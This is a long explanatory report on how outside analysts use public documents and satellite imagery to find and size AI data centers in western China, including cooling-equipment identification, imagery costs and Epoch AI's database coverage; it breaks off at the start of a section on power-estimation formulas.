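# Tracking data center construction in western China with satellite images

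## What is being built in western China, and the question put to the images

Since 2022 the Chinese government has steered data center construction from the crowded east coast towards the interior, under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute (东数西算). Large campuses have been built or are under construction on the grassland of Inner Mongolia, in the hills of Guizhou and on the dry plateaus of Gansu and Ningxia, with newer projects further west in Qinghai and Xinjiang. The owners publish little about the machines inside, so outside analysts track construction with satellite images, which show when work starts, how large the halls are and what equipment powers and cools them. Much of their interest is in whether many firms are building data centers for their own business or the state is assembling one very large AI project.

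### Power and compute

A data center is a building full of racks of servers. In an AI data center, most of the electricity goes to specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using a large body of data, and then to run it for users. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips work best close together on a very fast network. Running a model for users is easy to split among many sites.

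Analysts usually start from power, because power equipment is easier to see than chips. IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW). Facility power is IT power plus the power needed for cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. In a cold region, peak PUE is higher than the average PUE that Chinese regulations cap, because long winters lower the average but engineers have to size the chillers and transformers for the hottest afternoon of the year.

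Chips differ in performance, so computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, an American AI chip from 2022. A campus with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 has a facility power of 130 MW. An H100 with its share of the server and network takes roughly 1.4 kW of IT power, so the campus could run about 71,000 of them, for a capacity of 71,000 H100e. The roof would look the same if the halls held chips that drew as much power but had half the 8-bit performance, but capacity would be only about 36,000 H100e.

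Chinese officials use another unit, the petaflop (which they often write as "P"), equal to a million billion calculations per second. A thousand petaflops make one EFLOPS. An H100 delivers about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that precision one EFLOPS is about a thousand H100s.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

The government named the strategy in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*, and launched it in early 2022. Four of its eight hub regions contain or adjoin the big centers of demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong coast, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, are inland and matter most for satellite work. Within the hubs, the program directs investment to ten clusters, which are specific districts or new towns. The inland clusters include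 Horinger, near Inner Mongolia's capital Hohhot, Gui'an in Guizhou, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia. Ulanqab, between Hohhot and Beijing, is the other big construction area in Inner Mongolia. Xinjiang and Qinghai are not hubs, but Qi's *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例* reports from a government briefing that data centers are starting up there too. The 2025 reports of sites with banned Nvidia chips concern those two regions.

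Some of the construction began well before the national programme. *Mapping China's inland data centers* (Sinocities) dates China Telecom's first work at Horinger to 2011 and Guizhou's campaign for data centers to 2013. Inner Mongolia followed with a provincial plan in 2016. Apple put its first Chinese data center in Guizhou to comply with a law on keeping users' data in the country. A cluster in the interior is therefore weak evidence of a new national purpose, since provinces and companies had their own reasons to build there before the programme began.

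Cheap electricity is the main reason to build in western China. According to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, a China Mobile manager put the price for computing centers in Inner Mongolia at about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai. The 130 MW campus in the example, running at full power all year, would save at least 490 million yuan, or some 70 million dollars. The cold, dry air also reduces cooling costs, and land and labour cost less. Storage and model training can be done a thousand kilometres away, but self-driving cars need immediate responses and so rely on the eastern centers.

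Beijing has an energy motive as well. Wind and solar farms in the interior produce more than local users and the grid can take, so operators have to switch some of them off, which is called curtailment. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, puts national utilisation in 2025 at 94.3 percent for wind and 94.8 percent for solar, both down from the year before. Ma (2026) writes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the largest data center clusters sit in the regions with the highest curtailment. Ma reads the latest five-year energy plan as an attempt to make data centers absorb the surplus, because it replaces the phrase "data centers" with "computing power" and treats computing power as an electricity load to connect directly to clean sources. A companion plan for renewables requires developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power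 projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. They can meet the rule with a direct line or by buying certificates, so a data center can comply without using green power on site. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, a report from Ulanqab in late 2026, describes fossil fuels as still the main source there. A neighboring wind farm also doesn't show how large a campus is. The first phase of a wind and solar project with a dedicated line to a cluster near Hohhot has 360 MW of capacity but delivers, by the figures in Global Times, a little over 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 80 MW on average.

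### Who builds, and who approves

Internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) build their own data centers. Huawei, which makes the Ascend family of AI chips, runs its largest data center in Guizhou. The three state-owned telephone carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have sites in most of the inland clusters, and several state banks have planned facilities at Horinger. Landlords such as VNET, GDS and Chindata build data centers and rent them out. Chindata earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, so the company named on a site may not be the one using the machines. Energy companies supply dedicated wind and solar power, as the state-owned generator Huadian does near Hohhot. Sinocities found more private investment in Ulanqab and more carriers and banks around Hohhot.

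AI developers have recently joined them. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese makers of large models, are building data centers of a gigawatt or more in the north and northwest, according to Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*, an article on research by the energy analysts BloombergNEF. More than half of the country's data center projects are now in those regions. CBS News reported that up to 30,000 workers had been brought to Ulanqab.

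The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's central planner, shares control of data center development with the industry ministry, the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration. The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 action plan for low-carbon data centers, contains the clearest published siting rules. Under the plan, developers should place new large data centers in the hub clusters first. A city whose existing data centers have filled less than half their racks should, in principle, plan no new clusters or large projects. The hubs were to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

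A stricter rule may now apply. According to Prensa Libre, BloombergNEF's analysts say that large projects must get national approval before construction starts, a requirement Beijing introduced to limit speculative and duplicate investment. I have not found the official text. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026), the closest evidence I found, reports rumours in July that the NDRC and the industry ministry had circulated guidance on what local governments may build. An unpublished instruction to local officials might explain both reports, but that is a guess. If the rule is real, a large new site that breaks ground after mid-2026 probably has Beijing's consent, whoever owns it. That consent would not show that Beijing directs a private company's project.

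The state also exerts control through funding. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports guidelines that require any data center with government support to use only Chinese chips and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way.

### The national computing network

The government also wants to link the centers into what planners call a national integrated computing power network, so that users in Shanghai could rent capacity in Ningxia as easily as they draw power from the grid. According to state broadcaster figures on Huanqiu, the delay between any two of the eight hubs is about 20 milliseconds.

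The rules so far look like those of a marketplace. The Chinese government's *算力互联互通行动计划* (action plan for interconnecting compute) describes the effort as market-led and government-promoted, with common standards linking public computing resources nationwide by 2028. A 2026 notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization sets out one national node with regional and industry nodes below it, all sharing a system of identifiers and common rules for trading and scheduling. Fang Lei, an executive at a firm that sells computing, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that a model developer could buy capacity from two suppliers in different places and use both together. He thought the customer, not the supplier, should decide how to split the work.

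A much more centralized version is under discussion. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*, that agencies including the NDRC were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan (295 billion dollars) on data centers over five years. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Chinese suppliers, especially Huawei, would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, and the scattered sites would form one network by 2028. The sum excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and its details could still change. They said the data centers would be used for health care, transport and city administration.

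### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

A *consolidated national effort* is a state-directed programme that puts a large share of the country's AI chips under one authority for one training project. Every part of the definition must hold, so a state-owned carrier that rents a hundred thousand chips to hundreds of customers does not qualify, and neither does a government laboratory with a small cluster.

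*Commercial buildout* means construction by many owners, including state-owned carriers, each serving its own customers. It still counts as commercial when the state picks the region, subsidises the electricity and insists on Chinese chips. The definition is broad because almost nothing in China would count as commercial under a narrower one.

Some arrangements fall between the two and have some features of a national effort. In a state-steered cluster, a government chooses the site, arranges the power and decides whom the capacity should serve, while companies own and run the machines. Under the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (June 2026), for example, companies are to take part on market terms in a computing base in Xinjiang, with clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips, to serve users in Chongqing. A city government, not the national one, directs that project, and its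 product is cheap computing for local businesses.

Pooling by network is harder to classify. Many owners keep their centers, and a common system sends jobs to whichever has room. A network delay of twenty milliseconds doesn't prevent customers from renting distant chips, but it is a serious obstacle to training a single model across sites, because chips inside one building exchange results thousands of times faster. Developers would need methods that let distant groups of chips work independently for long stretches. With such methods, a state that already controlled the scheduling could consolidate the network by reserving much of it for one project, without any new construction that satellite images could show.

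Tao cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. If five American companies split their country's share evenly, each would have 14 percent, nearly as much as all of China. If a dozen Chinese firms divided China's share, each would be far behind those companies. One authority controlling all of it could, in theory, support a training run as large as any American company's, though a mixture of chips in scattered places would perform well below its nominal total. Foreign governments that are judging export controls, or looking for a counterpart in talks about AI, need to know whether China's capacity is divided or under one authority. A false alarm is also a risk, since a government that mistakes ordinary construction for a crash programme may start one of its own.

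### What the official totals leave open

China's AI computing capacity nationwide was 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, according to figures on Huanqiu. If that figure measures 16-bit arithmetic on AI chips, it would equal about 1.9 million H100s.

That reading is risky because officials use "compute" broadly. The Chinese government's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) includes network and storage capacity in the term. Many regional figures come without a numerical precision or chip type. Gansu's governor promised more than 150,000 petaflops of "total computing power" at Qingyang in 2026, according to China Daily's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects, says provincial legislature* (2026). Dagong Credit equates one EFLOPS with half a million ordinary server processors. At perhaps 300 watts each, those processors would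 draw 150 MW, while a thousand H100s, also rated at one EFLOPS, would draw 1.4 MW. Tao noted in late 2025 that many western sites still did general computing and storage, with little advanced AI work.

The change in the totals is also hard to explain. Tao gives an official figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. Xiao (2026), in *时代的选择，算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道*, quotes the industry ministry's figure for the end of that year as more than 1,590 EFLOPS. Either China doubled its AI capacity in six months or the counting method changed.

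Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing, but that projects in operation account for only 7.46 percent of that, or about 55 billion. The article likens the region's AI capacity in spring 2026, 277 EFLOPS, to that of a single American campus, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis.

Even perfect totals would not show how the chips are divided among owners. The closest thing to a breakdown is the energy administration's count of 42 clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, reported in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (Wang, 2026). If each had exactly 10,000 chips as good as an H100, together they would supply about 420 EFLOPS, roughly a quarter of the national figure. Either the rest is in smaller clusters, which would suggest less consolidation, or some of the 42 are far larger than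 10,000 chips, which would suggest more. Outsiders have only the totals and satellite images to go on, but officials may soon know which is true. *全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the industry ministry wants automatic monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at major computing companies by the end of 2026.

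## Finding the sites and recognising them from above

Analysts must find China's data centers before they can work out how much of the country's computing capacity each owner has. No public list gives the coordinates, so they use documents to narrow the search to a county, free satellite images to find cleared land, and a paid image to see what stands there. *Methodology* describes how the research group Epoch AI does this for its public database of AI data centers. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. There they found buildings that could be data centers, and recognised them as Amazon's by comparing them with one they had already identified in Indiana.

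American counties often post building and air-quality permits online, which can answer questions that satellite images leave unresolved. Chinese local governments publish much less, so finding documents about a site takes longer and yields a less precise location.

### From a document to a road

Before building a data center in China, a company registers the investment project with the local planning office. Many offices post the entries online, with the company's name, the district, the planned investment and often the number of racks. Registration costs little and some registered projects never break ground, so an entry is only a reason to look for construction. A project that will use more than five million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year also needs an energy-saving review. That is an average draw of less than 0.6 MW, so every AI data center worth tracking needs one. The approval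 often gives the expected yearly consumption.

Environmental filings can help locate a data center indirectly, through its substation (the installation that steps grid voltage down for the site). The rules require little paperwork for the data hall itself, but a substation that runs at 110 kilovolts or more needs an environmental report, and the standard form has a field for latitude and longitude. The grid company may file the report under the substation's name without mentioning the data center, in which case the analyst has to match the two by date, district and capacity.

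Land bureaus post land sales with the buyer and the area, and usually describe the plot by the roads around it. State-owned carriers buy equipment by public tender, and a tender for diesel generators may include their number, rating and delivery address. Job adverts appear later, and an operator hiring night-shift technicians for a named campus probably expects to run it soon.

Company and government statements can be just as useful. The landlord VNET announced a signing ceremony with the Ulanqab city government in March 2024. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates the first land clearing there to late March, so an analyst who read the announcement and checked the area that spring would have found the site at once. In 2025, Bloomberg reporters worked mainly from approvals, tenders and company filings to identify planned data centers in the western deserts, 39 of them by the count in Tom's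 Hardware. Such statements and filings show what someone intended to build, but not whether it was built.

Commercial directories are a weaker starting point. Data Center Map's *Alibaba Zhangbei Yun CDC II* places one Alibaba site in Hebei province "within 150 meters east of Township Road 023" and notes that the exact location isn't public. The directory lists two sister sites with nearly the same name, about 11 and 18 kilometres away, so an analyst could easily match a document about one site to an image of another. The distances also affect how many data centers an analyst counts, because Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to treat buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart.

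Some sources deliberately withhold locations. The public version of Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters omits the names and links for clusters in China and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Tom's Hardware covered a report that Z.ai had powered up a 1 GW data center built entirely on Chinese chips, but the original source didn't give its location. Tom's Hardware also noted that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

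An analyst with no documents can still start from the ten designated clusters. Data centers also attract other data centers. Epoch AI's analysts found unlisted Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while studying one of Meta's.

### Scanning a county for free

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph all of China at least every five days, clouds permitting, and anyone can download the pictures. Their ground resolution is 10 metres, meaning each pixel covers a 10-metre square. A hall 200 metres long and 60 metres wide appears as a block of 20 by 6 pixels, and a 20-hectare building plot covers about 2,000 pixels. A backup generator the size of a shipping container would fill about a third of one pixel.

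A computer screen shows roughly 200 square kilometres of such an image at full resolution. Horinger County covers some 3,400 square kilometres, so searching it takes about 17 screens and an hour's work. Analysts usually compare two cloud-free images taken a year apart in the same season and look for ground that has changed. The satellites also record near-infrared light, which living plants reflect strongly, so stripped soil stands out against the summer grassland of Inner Mongolia. The Gobi has hardly any vegetation to strip, so straight edges and new roads are better signs there.

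The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contains a good example of what 10-metre images can and can't show, from a data center site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024, the day before the owner announced that work had begun, shows the outline of the plot and a dark line inside it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road. From the first image alone, an analyst could have told that construction had started but not what the crew was building.

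*The Build-out*, Globaia's interactive chart of Epoch AI's data, illustrates its sites with Sentinel-2 images, which it describes as sharp enough to show the halls, the substation and the bare ground where the next building will go. The description is fair, but Globaia already knew the sites were data centers. Someone searching a county without knowing where to look can find a large construction site in Sentinel-2 images, but often can't tell whether it will become a data center or a battery factory.

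### Buying a sharper image

The analyst needs a commercial image with a ground resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres to make that distinction. Epoch AI buys most of its images through the reseller SkyWatch from satellite operators such as Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus. A buyer can choose an archived image or pay more to have a satellite take a new one, which is known as tasking.

| Image type | Ground resolution | How often | Cost | Main use |
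|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | Every 5 days or less | Free | Cleared land, large roofs |
| Sentinel-1, radar | About 20 m | Every 6 to 12 days | Free | New structures under cloud |
| Planet's daily images, optical | 3 to 4 m | Almost daily | Subscription | Narrowing down dates |
| Vantor or Airbus, optical | 30 to 50 cm | Archive or to order | About $15 to several hundred per km² | Identifying equipment |
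| Landsat, thermal | 100 m | Every 8 days | Free | Heat from a whole campus |
| HotSat-2, thermal | 3.5 m | To order | Commercial | Heat from single buildings |

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of a single recent, sharp optical image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Sellers set a minimum area, often 25 square kilometres for an archive image, so even at the cheapest rate an order costs about 375 dollars. Covering all of Horinger County once at that rate would cost about 51,000 dollars. People searching a whole county therefore use free images first and buy sharp ones only for the areas that look promising.

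The best satellites could photograph a given spot every day or two, but budgets limit the actual record to far fewer images. Epoch AI has four high-resolution images of the VNET campus taken since construction began in 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists seven for Huawei's campus near Hohhot, where work began in October 2023.

The US government can order American operators to withhold satellite images on national security grounds, and in March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to the commercial images it shares with allies. Images of China's interior still seem to be for sale, since Epoch AI's latest high-resolution picture of the Huawei campus dates from 20 August 2026. Chinese rules limit the images that domestic mapping services may show the public to a resolution of 50 centimetres or coarser. Baidu's maps are a free second source, but this limit makes them too coarse for counting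 small fans, and they often carry no date.

Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they work at night and through cloud. Steel frames and walls that meet flat ground at a right angle reflect the signal strongly, so a new hall appears as a new bright patch. This should help most in Guizhou, where weeks can pass without a clear optical image, and less in Ningxia or Xinjiang, where skies are usually clear. Neither expectation has been tested much for data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the subjects for future research.

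Thermal images record heat from roofs, chillers and transformers. Landsat's are free, but so coarse that a hall 200 metres long spans only two pixels. An analyst can use them to spot a hot campus in a cold desert, but rarely to tell which hall is warm. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, can resolve 3.5 metres, about a third of the length of a typical chiller. The Federation's study predicts useful signatures at that resolution, based on the specifications rather than a test over a known site. In the United States, Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a foreign analyst can't fly a drone over Inner Mongolia.

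### Cooling, generators and the power supply

Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment outside the hall, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The building itself is a poor guide because data halls, like most modern industrial buildings, tend to be large with flat, pale roofs.

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a hall that draws 50 MW has to get rid of about 50 MW of heat. Air-cooled chillers, which remove heat from the cooling water, are box-shaped machines that stand in rows on the roof or beside the hall, each with a grid of small fans on top. Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water and have a few much larger fans. At Google's data center in Omaha the tower fans are 5.5 metres across, or 11 pixels at a resolution of 50 centimetres. A chiller fan of about a metre is only 2 pixels wide at that resolution and 3 at 30 centimetres. The Federation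 of American Scientists therefore treats 50 centimetres as sufficient for most features but recommends finer than 30 centimetres for chiller fans. Epoch AI also wants 30 centimetres or less, because its analysts count the fans to estimate megawatts.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can throw an estimate far off. Epoch AI's analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size.

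*Generators.* Nearly all data centers use diesel generators for backup power. From above, these look like shipping containers evenly spaced in a row along the side of the hall. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, and their exhaust stacks sometimes cast a visible shadow. A generator 12 metres by 3 covers 24 by 6 pixels at 50-centimetre resolution, so an analyst can count the units without the most expensive images. Epoch AI describes the generators at Huawei's Horinger campus as standing in an enclosure in front of the hall, so an analyst there has to recognise the enclosure instead of looking for a row of separate boxes.

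*Substation.* In the United States a substation is usually an open grey lot full of steel frames, transformers and cables, large enough to show up in Sentinel-2 images. Chinese grid companies often put the equipment inside a plain rectangular building. The Federation's study gives several reasons for this, including compact gas-insulated switchgear, noise and, in hot and dry places, temperature control. An indoor substation looks like a small warehouse, but it has high-voltage lines leading to it. In a 50-centimetre image, an analyst can follow the pylons by their long shadows. If the last stretch of cable runs underground, the trench may show in images taken during construction.

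A substation beside a data center may serve a neighbouring factory, so its position alone is weak evidence that it powers the data center. If the substation and the halls went up in the same months and inside the same fence, they probably belong together.

Analysts can sometimes identify a data center before the building is finished. In February 2025, five halls at the VNET campus had chillers in place, but none had a complete roof. That month would also have been a good time to photograph the interior, since rack layouts sometimes show on the floor before the roof goes on.

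None of this identifies the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it because the number and type of chips are so hard to determine from them. Their objection applies more to measuring capacity than to finding sites. An image with all three features is good evidence of a large data center at that location, though it shows little about what the owner runs inside.

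### Buildings that look the same

Warehouses are the easiest to rule out. Like data halls, they have large pale roofs, but they have loading docks and trucks along the edges and little or no equipment outside. Dairy barns are a problem around Hohhot, where two of China's biggest milk companies have their headquarters. Their long parallel rows look much like data halls in a 10-metre image, but any sharper image is enough to tell them apart.

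Factories are harder to tell apart from data centers. Western China's aluminium smelters and plants that make polysilicon for solar panels draw hundreds of megawatts and have big substations, and many have cooling towers. But they also have chimneys, pipe bridges, storage tanks or heaps of raw material, and they lack a data center's long row of identical generators. Semiconductor plants look the most like data centers, with heavy cooling, backup power and a plain rectangular hall, but there are few of them in the far west.

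A different error is to mistake grid batteries for a data center's backup generators. Many wind and solar farms have rows of white battery containers next to them, which look like generators from above. These battery sites also have a substation, but they have no data hall.

Bitcoin mines were common in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia until China banned mining in 2021, and some of the sheds may still be there. Like other data centers, mines have racks of machines, a strong power connection and fans. But miners can tolerate outages and seldom pay for generators, so a site with power and fans but no backup generators may be a mine rather than an AI project.

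Older cloud centers have the same features as AI data centers but less of each, because ordinary servers produce less heat per square metre. Huawei began clearing three zones at Horinger on the same day in October 2023. Epoch AI found that the western and southern zones later received enough cooling for AI work but the northern zone did not, so an analyst who only counted roofs would have mistaken the northern zone's buildings for AI halls.

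A cloud center can also change into an AI center without growing. At Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, workers began fitting new chillers to three existing buildings in July 2024, according to Epoch AI's records as republished by Globaia (2026). Epoch AI expected that they had upgraded six by January 2026. Free images would have shown almost nothing, since the walls and the plot stayed the same. Searches for cleared land miss such conversions, and they could miss many, because many of the inland clusters were full of older halls before the AI boom.

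Some data centers have cooling equipment that is not easily visible from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, but a data center built this way can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, although their cooling towers are outside. In a cold, dry climate, an operator can also pass outside air over heat exchangers along the walls, which are hard to see from straight above. Epoch AI says modern AI data centers rarely lack visible cooling, and it expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips run hotter. Its evidence is mostly American, so these conclusions are less certain for Huawei or Alibaba.

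Two data centers in Guizhou would be hard to recognise by comparing them with a template of a typical site. Taipei Times (2026) describes Huawei's largest data center there as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge, recognisable by its low, permanent hum. From above, it would look like a resort or a university. Tencent put part of its Gui'an data center in tunnels inside a hill, so those halls have no roofs to photograph. Both companies have publicised these sites, so nobody needed to discover them. A company that wanted secrecy could use the same designs, but it would still need a grid connection and a way to remove heat, and both tend to leave traces on the surface.

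### Shifted maps, dust and snow

Chinese law requires maps published in the country to use an official coordinate system, GCJ-02, that displaces every point by an irregular amount, commonly 300 to 500 metres. Baidu's maps add a further shift. Satellite images from Sentinel-2, Vantor or Airbus use true coordinates, so if an analyst copies a position from a Chinese map into Google Earth, the marker can be half a kilometre off, or 50 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. This hardly matters for an isolated site in the desert, but in a cluster such as Horinger, where carriers, banks and Huawei have built near one another, the marker may fall on another company's building.

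Free software can correct the shift to within a few metres if the analyst knows which coordinate system the source used. Official filings generally use the national survey grid, which agrees with satellite coordinates to within a metre, so converting them introduces a shift that wasn't there. The safest check is to find a visible feature in the image, such as a road junction named in the land sale.

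Spring dust storms blur images from Inner Mongolia to Xinjiang, and settled dust gives a pale roof nearly the same color as the ground around it. A roof that is hard to see may be dusty rather than unfinished, and another image taken after rain or wind can show which. Snow hides cleared ground and makes a half-built plot look untouched, so a winter image with snow on the ground can't show that construction hasn't begun.

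Snow can also help show which chillers are running. In a December 2025 image of Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, some of the chillers on two buildings seemed to have snow in their fan holes. Epoch AI took this to mean that those units were idle and others were running, since warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow. This method requires images sharp enough to show individual fans.

### The missile silos near Hami

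In the summer of 2021, outside analysts searching the same deserts found two fields of missile silos that the Chinese government had not announced. Decker Eveleth, then working with the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 silos under construction near Yumen in Gansu, and the news broke at the end of June. Less than a month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, reported a second field near Hami in eastern Xinjiang, about 380 kilometres to the northwest. Korda had spotted it in commercial satellite images, and the company Planet then supplied sharper ones. Work there had started at the beginning of March. Domes already covered at least 14 silos, crews had cleared the ground for another 19, and the layout suggested a final total of about 110.

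Analysts searched systematically, with a good idea of what to look for. They knew the domes from a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, where similar shelters had covered earlier silos. The silos were about three kilometres apart on a nearly perfect grid. Wind farms don't need domes over their excavations, which counts against the claim by some Chinese commentators that the works at Yumen were a wind farm, though that was a reasonable guess for regularly spaced foundations in Gansu.

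The find shows that a patient outsider can spot a large state project in this desert, even a military one, within five months. A 1 GW data center would cover much more ground in one place than a single silo, so its earthworks would be easier to see. But it would be harder to recognise than a silo field, which resembles little else, because a data hall looks like a warehouse until the cooling equipment arrives. According to the Federation's own data center study, finding such sites from scratch may not be feasible because the buildings can be too generic.

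Whether an analyst can find data centers from satellite images alone depends on how many large new buildings the area has. The Hami area has few large buildings outside its towns, mines and power plants, so someone could examine every new one. It covers roughly 140,000 square kilometres, or about 700 screens of Sentinel-2 imagery, which one person could search in a few weeks. A good image of every candidate would then cost thousands of dollars. In the industrial belts around Hohhot or Yinchuan, the same search would turn up hundreds of new roofs, and the analyst would need documents to choose among them.

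### Automatic detection

Software could screen the images first, but the Federation of American Scientists calls automatic detection of data centers "primarily conceptual" for now, because it would need a large set of labelled training images and because data centers look much like other industrial buildings. No published error rate for a data center detector seems to exist.

Missile sites have had more attention than data centers. In 2017 Richard Marcum, Curt Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained neural networks to recognise Chinese surface-to-air missile sites and ran them over about 90,000 square kilometres of the southeast. Analysts who reviewed only the sites the software flagged took 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours for a search by eye, and were about as accurate, at around 90 percent. A data center detector would probably do worse, because the missile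 sites had a distinctive shape, with launch pads arranged around a radar, and the networks had many known examples to learn from.

Even a fairly good detector would produce mostly false alarms, since data halls are rare among large buildings. Suppose a province has 20,000 large industrial buildings, 100 of them data halls. A detector that finds 90 percent of the halls and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other buildings would flag 90 halls and 398 other buildings, so fewer than one in five flags would be right. An analyst could still use that list, because checking 488 buildings is far easier than checking 20,000. But it should not be published as a count of data centers, because it would include many other buildings and miss ten halls.

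Better inputs may matter more than better software. A program would discard most of the warehouses if it looked only for new substations of the right size, or checked each flagged building against land-sale and energy-review records. A person does essentially the same thing, but a program would have difficulty getting Chinese records in bulk.

### How much the best database covers

Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025 with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The database then covered 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 6 November is 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78. The interval is wide because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. A later version of the database has 99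 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

Three of the 86 sites in the directory in September were Chinese. Globaia attributes the small number to what open sources can verify and warns against treating it as a sign of where companies are building. Three Chinese entries are easy to identify in the directory. They are Huawei's campus at Horinger and the VNET campus at Ulanqab, both in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, in Hebei near Beijing. The Horinger entry also uses Epoch AI's estimate of building times at a Huawei campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, so a fourth entry may exist or be on the way. The overview of the 99 sites gives no count for China.

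Epoch AI credits the three sites with about 81,000, 123,000 and 32,000 H100e, a total of 236,000. Its whole database held about 13.9 million H100e in early September, so the Chinese share was under 2 percent. If the database covers 44 percent of the world's capacity, the world has about 32 million H100e, and China's estimated 15 percent would be about 4.7 million. The three sites would then make up about 5 percent of China's capacity. If the official Chinese total for March 2026 really means 1.9 million H100s, they would make up about 12 percent. On either estimate, the database covers a far smaller share of capacity in China than in the rest of the world, so the headline figure of 45 percent doesn't apply to China.

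The selection rules explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* sets a threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, lower outside the United States, and excludes most sites that opened before 2024. Many Chinese centers are smaller or older than that. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, counted more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Some of these may never have opened, so 250 isn't a reliable total either, but even if only half exist, three entries are a tiny sample.

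A very large campus is harder to miss than a small one because it needs more land, a bigger power line and thousands of workers. The database is therefore better at ruling out a giant project than its coverage of China suggests, though how much better is unknown. Size alone is not a reliable guide, because Z.ai's reported gigawatt site has no published location and none of the three entries is in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia, Qinghai or Xinjiang. A site there may be missing only because nobody has yet bought a satellite image of it.

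## Estimating power and computing capacity

Satellite images don't show how much computing a campus holds, even when an analyst can recognise its equipment. Analysts usually estimate this in stages, starting with the fans on the roof and ending with a number of H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI publishes its formulas, so anyone can check which parts of an estimate come from an image and which from an assumption.

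### From fans to megawatts

A cooling plant has to remove enough heat on the hottest day of the year while every server is busy, so its size indicates the most power the servers can draw. Epoch AI's analysts collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict how much heat a unit can remove. The models use the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, all of which are visible from above. Chillers and cooling towers need separate models, because a tower removes far more heat per fan.

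The analysts then apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

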